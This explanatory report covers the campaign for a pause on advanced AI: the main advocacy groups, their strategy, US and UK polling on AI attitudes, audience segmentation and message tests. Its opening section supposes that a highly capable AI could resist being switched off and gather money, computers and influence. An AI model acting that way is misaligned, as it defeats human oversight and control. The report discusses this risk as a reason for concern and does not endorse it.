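# Winning Public Support for a Pause on AI: Messages, Coalitions and the Risk of Losing Allies

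## What a pause on AI means and whom its advocates need to persuade

A pause on AI is a halt, temporary or indefinite, in developing AI systems above some level of capability, usually until their makers meet stated safety conditions. It would not affect most existing software. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wanted to stop the training of general-purpose systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but exempt narrow tools such as the image recognition that helps doctors diagnose cancer. AI companies passed that threshold long ago, and the group now asks for a pause on all advanced general-purpose AI, which a binding international treaty would eventually enforce.

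Advocates of a pause fear superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Companies train modern AI systems on vast amounts of data and reward the behaviour they want, rather than programming in each goal. The resulting systems behave well in the situations someone thought to check, but nobody can yet inspect a trained model and establish what it would pursue in all the others. If a chatbot pursues the wrong goal, the consequences are mostly survivable. A system that could out-plan its makers would be more dangerous, because almost any goal would give it a reason to stop people from switching it off and to gather money, computers and influence. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls it extremely reckless to build AI more intelligent than all humans with anything like today's technical understanding.

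People who take the danger seriously disagree widely about its size. One figure circulating in September 2026 was a 10 per cent chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reports that Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, considered even that "somewhat optimistic" if development continues. A company could slow down on its own, but it would expect a less careful rival to overtake it, and governments reason the same way about other countries. Advocates of a pause therefore demand a rule that binds everyone.

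### The main groups

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023 as an online chat server for worried volunteers. It now has more than fifteen national groups and asks ordinary citizens to write to their representatives, join lawful protests and recruit their friends. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership, though outsiders often confuse the two.

ControlAI, a London non-profit, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, and its staff argue for this in private briefings with legislators. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, spent two decades on technical research before turning to advocacy. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes the treaty that MIRI's researchers have in mind, under which an international body would monitor AI development and enforce a ban on large-scale training. MIRI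 writes mainly for governments, though its leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reached general readers in 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, specialises in open letters with prominent signatories, and so speaks to the news-reading public and to politicians at once. In March 2026 it joined ControlAI, PauseAI, trade unions and Christian organisations in signing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Stop AI is much smaller. It wants a permanent ban, and its members have blockaded OpenAI's offices in San Francisco to get the attention of employees, passers-by and reporters. (Stop the AI Race, which also protests in the Bay Area, is a different group.)

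In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes use a scheme from the American activist Bill Moyer to explain how these efforts fit together. Moyer held that a lasting movement needs citizens, reformers, rebels and "change agents" who organise the citizens. Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive, and the essay, from June 2026, is partly an appeal for money. They cast ControlAI and MIRI as reformers and PauseAI as the change agent. PauseAI also holds protests, as rebels do, but da Rui and Fournes want them to look mainstream and to show politicians how many people care.

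### From an open letter to street marches

FLI published the first famous demand for a pause in March 2023, in a letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Elon Musk signed it, but no laboratory stopped. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, which was easier for them because the statement did not call on anyone to stop anything. In October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and strong public support for building it. The signatories included Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince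 Harry.

The campaign's street protests stayed small. Two people attended PauseAI UK's first protest in 2023. About 300 people joined a march through London in February 2026, which PauseAI called the largest AI safety protest up to then. PauseAI organised the march jointly with groups concerned about AI's present harms.

The campaign for a pause grew sharply in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter warning that AI laboratories were gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. The letter drew more than 100 million views within days, and tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI UK. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders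 and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency sets rules. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, but noted that AI had disrupted the usual party alliances.

Political funding had also begun to shift. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million but reported no new donations for the third quarter of 2026. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) found that funds favouring AI safety had become a major force in the midterm elections. On 20 October, a new organisation called Irreplaceable, founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists, held a "Freeze AI" walkout across 50 American cities and college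 campuses. By the end of the year, some of the largest actions for a pause came from people outside the groups that had first proposed one.

### The argument for a constituency

Da Rui and Fournes use an imagined scene to explain why a politician who accepts the danger would do nothing about it. An expert from ControlAI briefs a member of the European Parliament, who finds the case convincing and then returns to other business. Acting would use up political capital, set her against an industry that her own government is courting, and put her ahead of colleagues who prefer to wait. None of her voters has written to her about it. In a second version, the briefing is identical, but constituents have been writing to her for six months, and she can now take the political risk of acting.

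At a conference that PauseAI held in the European Parliament in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green MEP, agreed with the group's position and asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes conclude that the position lacks a constituency, meaning an organised body of voters that politicians can see and count. The letters need not be eloquent, since experts make the argument and the letters show that voters will remember the issue. Fournes, who used to work in finance, draws a comparison with fund managers, who keep their clients if they lose money along with everyone else but not if they lose it alone. Few people therefore want to hold an unusual view by themselves, and a visible crowd of supporters makes the view safer to hold.

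They argue that a treaty would need agreement among experts, willing governments in several major powers, a technical plan ready for use, and an organisation able to turn a sudden event into political action, as well as a constituency. They insist that this organisation has to exist before the event.

PauseAI had run on less than $600,000 since 2023, and in June it expected to run out of money in October 2026. It estimated that it needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. Even after the September surge, Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, described groups like PauseAI as very underfunded compared with other AI safety work.

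The evidence for the argument is limited. A politician who tells campaigners to come back with more public support may be describing a real obstacle or politely ending the conversation. PauseAI can point to eight members at its Brussels conference, more than 40 members of the German parliament briefed, and thousands of emails sent, but these figures measure effort and access more than changed votes. Da Rui and Fournes also concede that earlier international moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, came about without a strong constituency. They reply that AI has far more money and state ambition behind it.

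The Coxon affair supports them only in part. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the affair brought three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one piece of legislation, which years of hearings had failed to do. Public attention clearly mattered, but one insider's letter triggered the affair, and the senators acted within days, before most of the new recruits could have written to anyone.

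### Quiet diplomacy, and doubts about the goal

Some people who share the fear of extinction would rather work out of sight, drafting legislation, designing safety tests and negotiating with officials and companies. They worry that chanting outside an office makes the whole field look unserious to the people they are trying to persuade. A reader of da Rui and Fournes passed on a sharper objection from a private group chat. It argued that a public movement creates a lot of political will, which better-organised interests can capture. The result might be rules that entrench the leading AI companies or leave China alone in the lead. The example given was the Interstate Commerce Commission, the American railway regulator, which on this telling was taken over by hostile interests. Private negotiation is somewhat protected from this because it gives outsiders less to capture.

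Other readers answered that any regulator risks capture, whoever lobbied for it, so the objection counts against all AI regulation. That reply goes too far, since a mass movement may well be easier to capture than a small circle of negotiators. But when negotiators work in secret, outsiders can't check whether they are achieving anything, and officials can drop their promises without the public knowing.

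Other critics think a pause is the wrong goal. AI may speed up medicine and economic growth, so they argue that each year of delay also harms people, though less visibly. They say that registers of advanced chips, compulsory testing and better security against theft would be useful in themselves, while a pause alone would only provide more time. A pause could also backfire if it limits computing power while training methods keep improving, because the first large training run afterwards might produce a sudden leap in ability. Pause advocates reply that safety research needs more time, that tests achieve little unless a failed test stops something, and that a treaty could raise the limits in small steps. Much of the disagreement depends on how likely catastrophe is without a pause and how much of that danger a few years would remove, and nobody can measure either well. Someone who thinks catastrophe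 is very unlikely can therefore understand the case for a pause and still reject it.

### Frame, salience and mobilisation

In the study of social movements, a *frame* is a way of presenting what is wrong, who is responsible and what should be done. In PauseAI's frame, a handful of laboratories caught in a race are endangering everyone, and governments should agree to stop them. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* blames many of the same companies, but for misinformation, surveillance, the use of copyrighted work and damage to the environment, and it calls for democratic oversight and regulation. Someone could accept all of Pull The Plug's frame and have no opinion about a pause.

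*Salience is* how important people think an issue is compared with others, as distinct from which side they take. A volunteer with PauseAI Australia recalled a first meeting with a politician's aide, who claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI. The volunteer found this hard to believe, having seen surveys in which four fifths of people worried about AI's downsides. The aide's claim and the surveys could both be true, because people can dislike where AI is going but still write to their representative about rent or hospitals instead.

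*Mobilisation* means turning agreement into action, such as signing, donating, voting on the issue or joining a protest. Campaigns lose many supporters at this stage. Tens of thousands signed up in September, but PauseAI's London march on 21 November drew around 1,000 people according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), and hundreds according to *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu. Some gap was to be expected, because marching takes much more time than signing up. In San Francisco, where much of the industry is based, the October walkout brought about two dozen people to OpenAI's office, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026).

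### One message, several audiences

Campaigners cannot choose who sees their interviews and placards, so the same message reaches undecided people, committed supporters, possible allies and opponents.

Campaigners often quote AI companies' own leaders on the danger of AI. These quotes may be the most persuasive thing they can offer someone who has never thought about the subject, since the leaders have every reason to play the danger down. Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) shows a different reaction, from a group that campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare. Its director, Evan Greer, accepts that the technology is dangerous but sees the executives as self-interested billionaires whose statements deserve little trust, and wants them held to account for harm they have already done. A leaflet that treats those executives as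 honest witnesses could put off such an ally, and hardened sceptics already suspect that the warnings are marketing.

Talking about jobs has a similar double effect. In 2026 PauseAI ran a campaign under the slogan "AI is not just coming for your job", which used worries about employment to start a conversation about extinction risk. The campaign brought in six partner organisations in France. But the committed core did not join over jobs. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, a volunteer who put her astrophysics degree on hold because she believed AI could end humanity within two years. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI, and tries to bring every conversation back to extinction. A technical safety researcher welcomed this and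 complained that PauseAI's British branch did not do the same.

Moral condemnation divides listeners even more sharply. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, publicly tells people who work for AI companies, often by name, that what they are doing is wrong. One reader of da Rui and Fournes read Elmore's posts, liked much of their content and began considering a donation. Another, who works with others in AI safety and had been a target of the posts, vowed never to donate to PauseAI US, and would not fund the international PauseAI while the two shared a name. A survey of undecided adults would not have captured either reaction.

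## People without a settled view: how many there are and how they differ

Most evidence about people undecided about AI comes from surveys. Interviewers get an answer from almost everyone, including people who had never considered the question, so published percentages mix firm opinions with guesses.

### Three ways of being undecided

Some people have no opinion on a pause and will say so if the pollster offers "not sure" as an answer. A campaign's message may be the first thing they hear on the subject, and they have little prior knowledge to weigh it against. But people with no view on AI tend to follow little news about it, so the message may never reach them.

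Others have no opinion but produce one when an interviewer asks. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers "non-attitudes". In the late 1950s, researchers put the same questions to the same Americans three times over four years. Many people switched sides between interviews when asked whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. Their answers matched about as well four years apart as two years apart, whereas gradual changes of mind would have made the four-year match weaker. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views and that the rest answered almost at random. A campaign that surveys such people straight after showing them a video may count them as converts, though they could give the opposite answer a month later.

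In 1992, John Zaller explained much of the same wavering differently. He argued that most people hold many loose considerations about an issue, some of them conflicting, and that when asked for an opinion they average the few that come to mind. For example, a woman might have three worries about AI and three hopes for it, and recall three of the six at random each time a pollster calls. She would give a worried answer half the time, even though she meant every answer. If a campaign gave her a fourth worry that she remembered, she would give a worried answer 63 per cent of the time. A message can also work by bringing an old worry to mind, but an opponent can then undo the effect by reminding people about medical research or China.

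### How many people are undecided

Few polls count people with mixed feelings separately from people with no opinion. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 American adults, did so and found that 20 per cent thought AI's benefits and drawbacks for society were about equal, while 19 per cent did not know. For the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked more than 5,000 adults what AI would do to society over the next 20 years, and also offered separate answers for mixed views and no opinion.

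Two polls from June 2026 asked how people feel about AI. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) offered "equally concerned and excited" as an answer but had no "not sure" option. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which covers only likely voters, offered both "totally neutral" and "not sure".

| Poll | Leaning negative | Leaning positive | Mixed or neutral | Unsure |
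| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov, August 2025 | 36% | 25% | 20% | 19% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 40% | 16% | 31% | 13% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% | not offered |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 56% | 18% | 19% | 6% |

Around four in ten American adults lack a clear lean in either direction, and more of them have mixed feelings than have none. Not all of them are open to persuasion. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* that people who choose the middle answer may be ambivalent or may hold a balanced view, which can be quite firm. An Ipsos survey of 32 countries, summarised by the Social Science Research Council, provides some direct evidence of ambivalence. Almost equal numbers called themselves excited and nervous about AI, and many called themselves both.

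In Pew's surveys, the middle group shrank in the months after ChatGPT's release. The share of Americans who were equally concerned and excited fell from 46 per cent in December 2022 to 36 per cent the following August, while the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 to 52 per cent. Neither figure has moved by more than two points since, despite three years of new products, open letters and protests. Individuals may still have changed their views in either direction.

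Fewer people are declining to answer. Quinnipiac University (2026) repeated several questions about AI after eleven months, and the share with no answer fell on three of them; the largest drop was from 15 to 9 per cent. Attitudes have also become more negative. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults told Bentley University and Gallup in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. This followed two years of improving attitudes (Gallup, 2026).

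The Coxon affair of September 2026 is a test of how far a sudden event can change opinion. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults that began on 24 September, soon after the resignation letter. In that poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast. In February, 63 per cent had told Gottfried and colleagues that it was advancing too quickly. The many people who signed up with PauseAI in September may mostly have agreed already. Comparing different pollsters' results is a rough method, though, and the Economist/YouGov poll had put the figure at 71 per cent in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

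### Who they are

Pew Research Center (2026) found that people who don't use AI chatbots were more likely to be unsure whether America or China was ahead in AI. About half of American adults never use a chatbot. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 29 per cent of men were neutral or unsure about AI, compared with 21 per cent of women.

The evidence on age is less clear. In that survey, a third of voters under 50 were neutral or unsure, compared with only 15 per cent of those over 65. Young voters were also the least concerned, at 41 per cent, compared with 73 per cent of the oldest. Yet Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society, and Gallup found that attitudes had cooled most among young adults. The surveys differ in samples and wording, and the AI Policy Institute's age groups are small. But young people who use AI every day and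 enjoy it, yet expect it to damage society, could also explain both results, and they would fit the ambivalence that Zaller described.

Many people's views on AI are not yet settled by party loyalty. Labow reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23 per cent chose the Democrats, 21 per cent chose the Republicans, and 39 per cent said neither could be trusted. Voters often adopt the opinions of politicians they already support, and Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that once an issue divides the parties, people follow their own side and pay less attention to the arguments. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, note that President Trump has opposed slowing development for fear that China would gain an advantage.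 If the parties take clearer sides, some undecided Republicans and Democrats may form a view without hearing from any campaign.

Many people also give AI little thought compared with other problems. The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants to mobilise the public on AI, surveyed the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A year later, GZERO Media (2026) reported on a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. People probably give AI more thought than they did in 2025, but the two surveys covered different countries, and a question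 about the next five years favours problems that people expect to grow.

### How wording changes support for a pause

The AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, which is close to what PauseAI wants. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66 per cent to 21. In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

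A campaigner could therefore quote 21, 63 or 82 per cent from a single poll. The 82 per cent comes from a statement presented without an alternative, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. The statement was also about AI smarter than humans, which sounds further away than the next model. The 21 per cent comes from a question that also offered standards meant to stop AI from evading human control, so respondents were offered the promise of much of what a ban would achieve without stopping anything. Advocates of a pause would answer that nobody knows how to write such standards. The institute concludes that voters who chose the ban over no regulation were mainly rejecting the lack of rules, and the answers to its questions about data centres support this. An identically worded ban on local data centres drew 57 per cent when the alternative had no AI-specific rules and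 38 per cent when the alternative included safeguards.

Some people also support two policies that exclude each other. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third must have supported both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes Americans in September as wanting to slow AI down but not stop it, a description that fits most of these results.

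Mentioning a small drawback does not always reduce support. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports a poll in which 77 per cent wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress was slower, while 23 per cent preferred rapid advance. But the question also mentioned a drawback of speed, the risk of mistakes, and offered no middle answer. The poll cannot show how many people would accept a pause that delayed a medical treatment or let China take the lead.

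The number of people who choose a middle answer depends on its wording. In June 2026, 37 per cent of Pew's respondents chose "equally concerned and excited", but only 19 per cent of the AI Policy Institute's called themselves "totally neutral". A person with strong feelings in both directions can truthfully choose the first answer but not the second. The share who were concerned differed by only four points between the two polls, while the share who were excited was 9 per cent in Pew's and 18 per cent in the AI Policy Institute's.

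When a poll offers "not sure" as an answer, some people who would otherwise say AI's pace is fine seem to choose it. Gottfried and colleagues offered it, and 16 per cent chose it, while 19 per cent called the pace about right. In the AP-NORC poll, where almost everyone chose a pace, 27 per cent called it about right and 8 per cent too slow. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was nearly the same in both polls. If the comparison holds, worry about AI's speed does not come mainly from people guessing.

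Far more people are unsure on some questions than on others. In Quinnipiac University (2025), 54 per cent said they did not know enough to say whether the people leading AI development represent their interests, an answer the question offered them. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a third of adults were unsure when asked to choose between the federal government and the states. Nobody was unsure about new data centres in their area, but 30 per cent neither supported nor opposed them, and a count of "not sure" answers would miss this group.

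At least some people do have preferences about how AI should be regulated. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented regulations and asked which they preferred. The regulations varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, who enforced them, and whether they were national or international. People chose the safety-first versions more often, by 12 percentage points, and they preferred them whether the rules concerned work, policing or war. If everyone had chosen at random, the gap would have been close to zero. But a minority with firm preferences could produce a 12-point gap alone, so many people may still have chosen at random.

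### Whether fear of losing control has faded

Reports conflict on whether concern about humans losing control of AI has changed. Trippenbach and colleagues write that it has held steady at around 60 per cent, citing a British government survey from 2023 and Seismic's five-country survey from 2025. Their claim therefore rests on similar results from different populations, not on one question repeated over time. Another estimate is that concern fell from 67 per cent to 36 per cent.

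A fall of 31 points would be extraordinary compared with the results of questions that pollsters have repeated. Pew's measure of general concern was 52 per cent in both 2023 and 2026, and the Bentley-Gallup measure of harm rose in the past year. The 36 per cent figure also doesn't fit the more direct evidence from 2026. CBS News reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and 84 per cent of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute agreed that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should address it. Asking a different question could explain such a drop, because people can worry about a loss of control and still think it improbable. Trippenbach and colleagues note that the public considers catastrophe from AI unlikely.

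Campaigners should therefore not cite the fall from 67 to 36 unless someone can produce results from the same question on both dates. A majority was probably worried in 2023 and probably still is. It is harder to say what happened in between, partly because few good studies have tracked the same attitudes over time, according to *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of the field by Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025).

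### How Seismic divided the public

Seismic used its 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each country to look for groups a campaign might reach. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the method.

Each person saw fifteen pairs of opposing statements and marked where they stood between the two statements in each pair. The researchers rescaled the answers so that every question had an average of zero and the same spread. This kept questions where people used more of the scale from dominating the results. They also weighted the answers so that each sample matched its population and each country counted equally.

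Many of the fifteen answers overlapped, since people who expect AI to hurt the economy often expect it to hurt other things. The researchers therefore used *principal component analysis*, which replaces the original answers with a new set of scores, each a weighted sum of all fifteen. The method chooses the weights so that the first score captures as much of the variation between people as a single score can, and the next captures as much as possible of what remains without correlating with the first. The first three scores captured 49 per cent of the variation, so they missed about half of it.

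The researchers then fitted a *Gaussian mixture model*, which treats the population as a set of overlapping clouds, each shaped like a bell curve in several dimensions:

p(x) = Σ πₖ N(x | μₖ, Σₖ)

Here p(x) is how common a given set of scores x is, πₖ is the share of people in cloud k, μₖ is the cloud's centre and Σₖ describes its width and tilt. A computer starts with a guess at the clouds, calculates each person's probability of belonging to each one, redraws the clouds using those probabilities, and repeats the last two steps until the results barely change.

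Adding clouds always improves the fit, so the researchers used the Bayesian Information Criterion to decide when to stop. The criterion is m log n − 2 log L, where m is the number of quantities the model estimates, n is the number of people and L measures the fit. A lower score is better, so an extra cloud has to improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for the quantities it adds. On this basis they chose twenty clouds, and they assigned each person to the most probable one.

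Finally, they picked five of the twenty segments. People in these five were more concerned than average about some aspect of AI, or thought their jobs were more exposed to it, and were more willing to take civic action.

Trippenbach and colleagues concentrate on two of the five segments. *Tech-Positive Urbanites* tend to be well educated, to work in mid-level white-collar jobs and to protest much more often than other people. They are keen users of AI and are more willing than most to trust it with their finances or with mentoring their children. They are twice as likely as the average person to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. *World Guardians* are older, richer and socially progressive, and they vote and sign petitions. They worry less about their own jobs than about future generations, climate change and the use of AI in war. Sixty per cent think there is too little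 regulation, the highest share in any segment. Seismic estimates that the five countries have 20.2 million Tech-Positive Urbanites and 31.2 million World Guardians, together a little over a tenth of the adults.

### Undecided, or easy to mobilise?

These segments may not exist outside the model. A Gaussian mixture model will divide people into groups even when their opinions vary smoothly, because it can fit almost any lopsided spread of answers by adding more bell curves. Assigning each person to one segment also hides who was nearly as likely to belong to another. The researchers could have tested the segments by fitting the model to two random halves of the sample, or by interviewing the same people again after six months to see how many had changed segment, but they report neither test.

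Even if the segments are stable, they don't describe the undecided public. Seismic chose them for concern and readiness to act, so it left out the people least interested in AI or politics. Trippenbach and colleagues call the segments the easiest to mobilise and do not claim that they lack opinions. World Guardians mostly know which side they are on, and a campaign would need to persuade them that AI deserves time they now give to other causes. Tech-Positive Urbanites are a better example of people with mixed views, since they like a technology they expect to take their work. A message about jobs might move them, as Seismic's later message test suggests for the public at large, but advertising for better chatbots might move them the other way.

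The Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) describes the five segments as the groups closest to advocacy and civic action, so they are a good place to start for a campaign that needs volunteers quickly. A campaign that needs a majority has to reach people who sign fewer petitions and read less news, and the segments are much less useful for finding them.

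## Which AI harms move people: what the message tests measured

Two studies tested which AI harm a campaign should talk about first. Extinction came last in both, but the top harm differed. In October 2025, Americans comparing short messages about AI preferred those about jobs. In a British experiment from early 2026, people who read about environmental damage were the most willing to act.

### The American message test

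Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They kept the messages similar in length, but some warned of a danger, some appealed to what other people think, and some told a brief story. They tested the messages online with 1,063 American adults on 20 and 21 October 2025 and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

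The researchers used a survey method called MaxDiff to learn which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling. On an ordinary rating scale, many people give high marks to everything, whereas MaxDiff forces them to choose.

Each person saw 15 × 4 = 60 messages in all, so each of the 18 came up 60 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3 times per person, or about 3,500 times across the sample. The simplest MaxDiff score takes the number of times people picked a message as best, subtracts the number of times they picked it as worst, and divides by how often it appeared:

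score = (best − worst) ÷ appearances

A message that people always picked as best would score 1, and one they always picked as worst would score −1. Every question produces one best pick and one worst pick, so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores add up to zero. When messages about jobs score above zero, others must score below it.

A negative score therefore means only that people preferred other messages on the list. Suppose that 10 per cent of people would sign a petition without seeing any message, and that each of the 18 messages would raise this to between 20 and 25 per cent. The message ranked last would still at least double the number of signatures. A message could also rank first without having any effect, if the other 17 were no better. To find out whether a message works, a campaign has to compare people who saw it with people who did not.

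Messages about jobs scored highest. Children came second, and the three messages about them did about equally well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, perhaps helped by international tensions. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest. A message's theme mattered more than its approach, although plain warnings worked best for both jobs and children.

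Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could greatly lower the theme's average. This happened to mental health, where people disliked a message about an AI therapist making someone doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average would have been zero, the midpoint of the scale. Something similar may have happened to existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested very few of the messages a campaign could write.

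The ranking of themes varied somewhat between groups. People over 65 with grown-up children responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs. Women favoured the child messages more than men did, and even people without children ranked them second. Adults aged 25 to 34 tended to favour messages about inequality, those aged 35 to 44 mental health, and Trump voters and the oldest respondents weapons of mass destruction. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme across all demographics, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. That group probably had little more than a hundred members, and with so many groups and themes, some of the differences will be due to chance.

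Other studies suggest that messages about extinction can persuade even people who prefer other messages. In a pilot study by Wilson, people spent three minutes reading an article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52 per cent said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56 per cent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. People tend to overstate how much an article has changed their minds, especially just after reading it. But in larger experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also found that reading about existential risk raises concern about catastrophe.

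### The British trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches protest movements, wanted to know why so few people act on their worries about AI. Its director wrote in a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors fund research, that concern was widespread but there was very little protest. The lab planned to show different people texts about different harms, then measure both what they said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

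The resulting trial covered 3,467 British adults and eleven harms. The lab assigned the texts at random, so any large difference between the groups afterwards should come from the texts rather than from who read them. It also preregistered the trial, writing down its plan in advance so that it could not simply pick whichever comparison came out best.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, reports some of the results on an index of willingness to act that runs up to 100. Environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

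These scores give the order of the harms but not the size of the differences. The founder quotes them without the formula. Since the top score is exactly 100, the lab probably set the scale relative to the winner. If zero stands for people who read about no harm, extinction would score 14 if it raised willingness by 1.4 points and environmental harms raised it by 10, or if the increases were 0.14 points and 1 point. A campaign would lose a lot by choosing the extinction message in the first case, but the choice would hardly matter in the second.

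The petition figure combines everyone in the study, so it does not show which texts led people to sign. Signatures alone would also be a weak basis for comparing the harms. If the eleven groups were about equal in size, each had around 315 people. With a quarter of them signing, two groups would have to differ by about seven percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Ratings of willingness can reveal smaller differences, but they measure only what people say they would do.

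### Why jobs won only one of the tests

| | American message test | British trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 1,063 | 3,467 |
| Task | Compare messages and pick the best and worst | Read about a harm, then say what they would do |
| Number of harms | Six | Eleven |
| Environment on the list | No | Yes |
| Real action | None | A petition |
| First place | Jobs | Environment |
| Last place | Existential risk | Extinction |

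The results of the two tests are more alike than their top-ranked messages suggest. Jobs beat extinction in both countries. Children did well in America and relationships did poorly in Britain, but a message about a chatbot harming a teenager is very different from one about adults with AI companions. The American test also had no environmental messages to compare with jobs. Leaving out the environment was common at the time. Clearer Thinking, which studied 16 concerns about AI in the same month as the American test, also left out data centres and energy use, and noted that both had become more prominent during the study.

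The tasks also differed. People comparing four messages have to judge which gives the best reason to act, and losing a job is an obvious and respectable reason. The British trial measured how willing people were to act after reading about a harm. A text can only change that willingness if it adds to what they already think. Job loss is often the first AI harm people mention, so another paragraph about it may add little, whereas many readers may never have thought about how much water and electricity a data centre uses.

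British indifference to job loss is an unlikely explanation. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), seven in ten people in the UK were worried about AI's economic impact, six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it creates, and half expected the effect to be worse than a normal recession. Other differences between the countries and the months between the tests could still matter. A researcher could separate these explanations by testing the same messages with both methods in one country.

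### Why worry does not always lead to action

Autonomous weapons worried people most in the British trial. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on PauseAI's London march in February 2026, mentions research by Social Change Lab that found them the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Environmental harms worried people less but scored higher on willingness to act. That is a reason to doubt the conclusion the Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) draws from the weapons finding, that AI-enabled warfare is the issue most likely to prompt protest.

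Attitudes to job loss show one reason for the gap. Trippenbach and colleagues also ran focus groups, in which people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. Someone who thinks this way may respond to a message about AI and employment by enrolling on a course rather than supporting a campaign.

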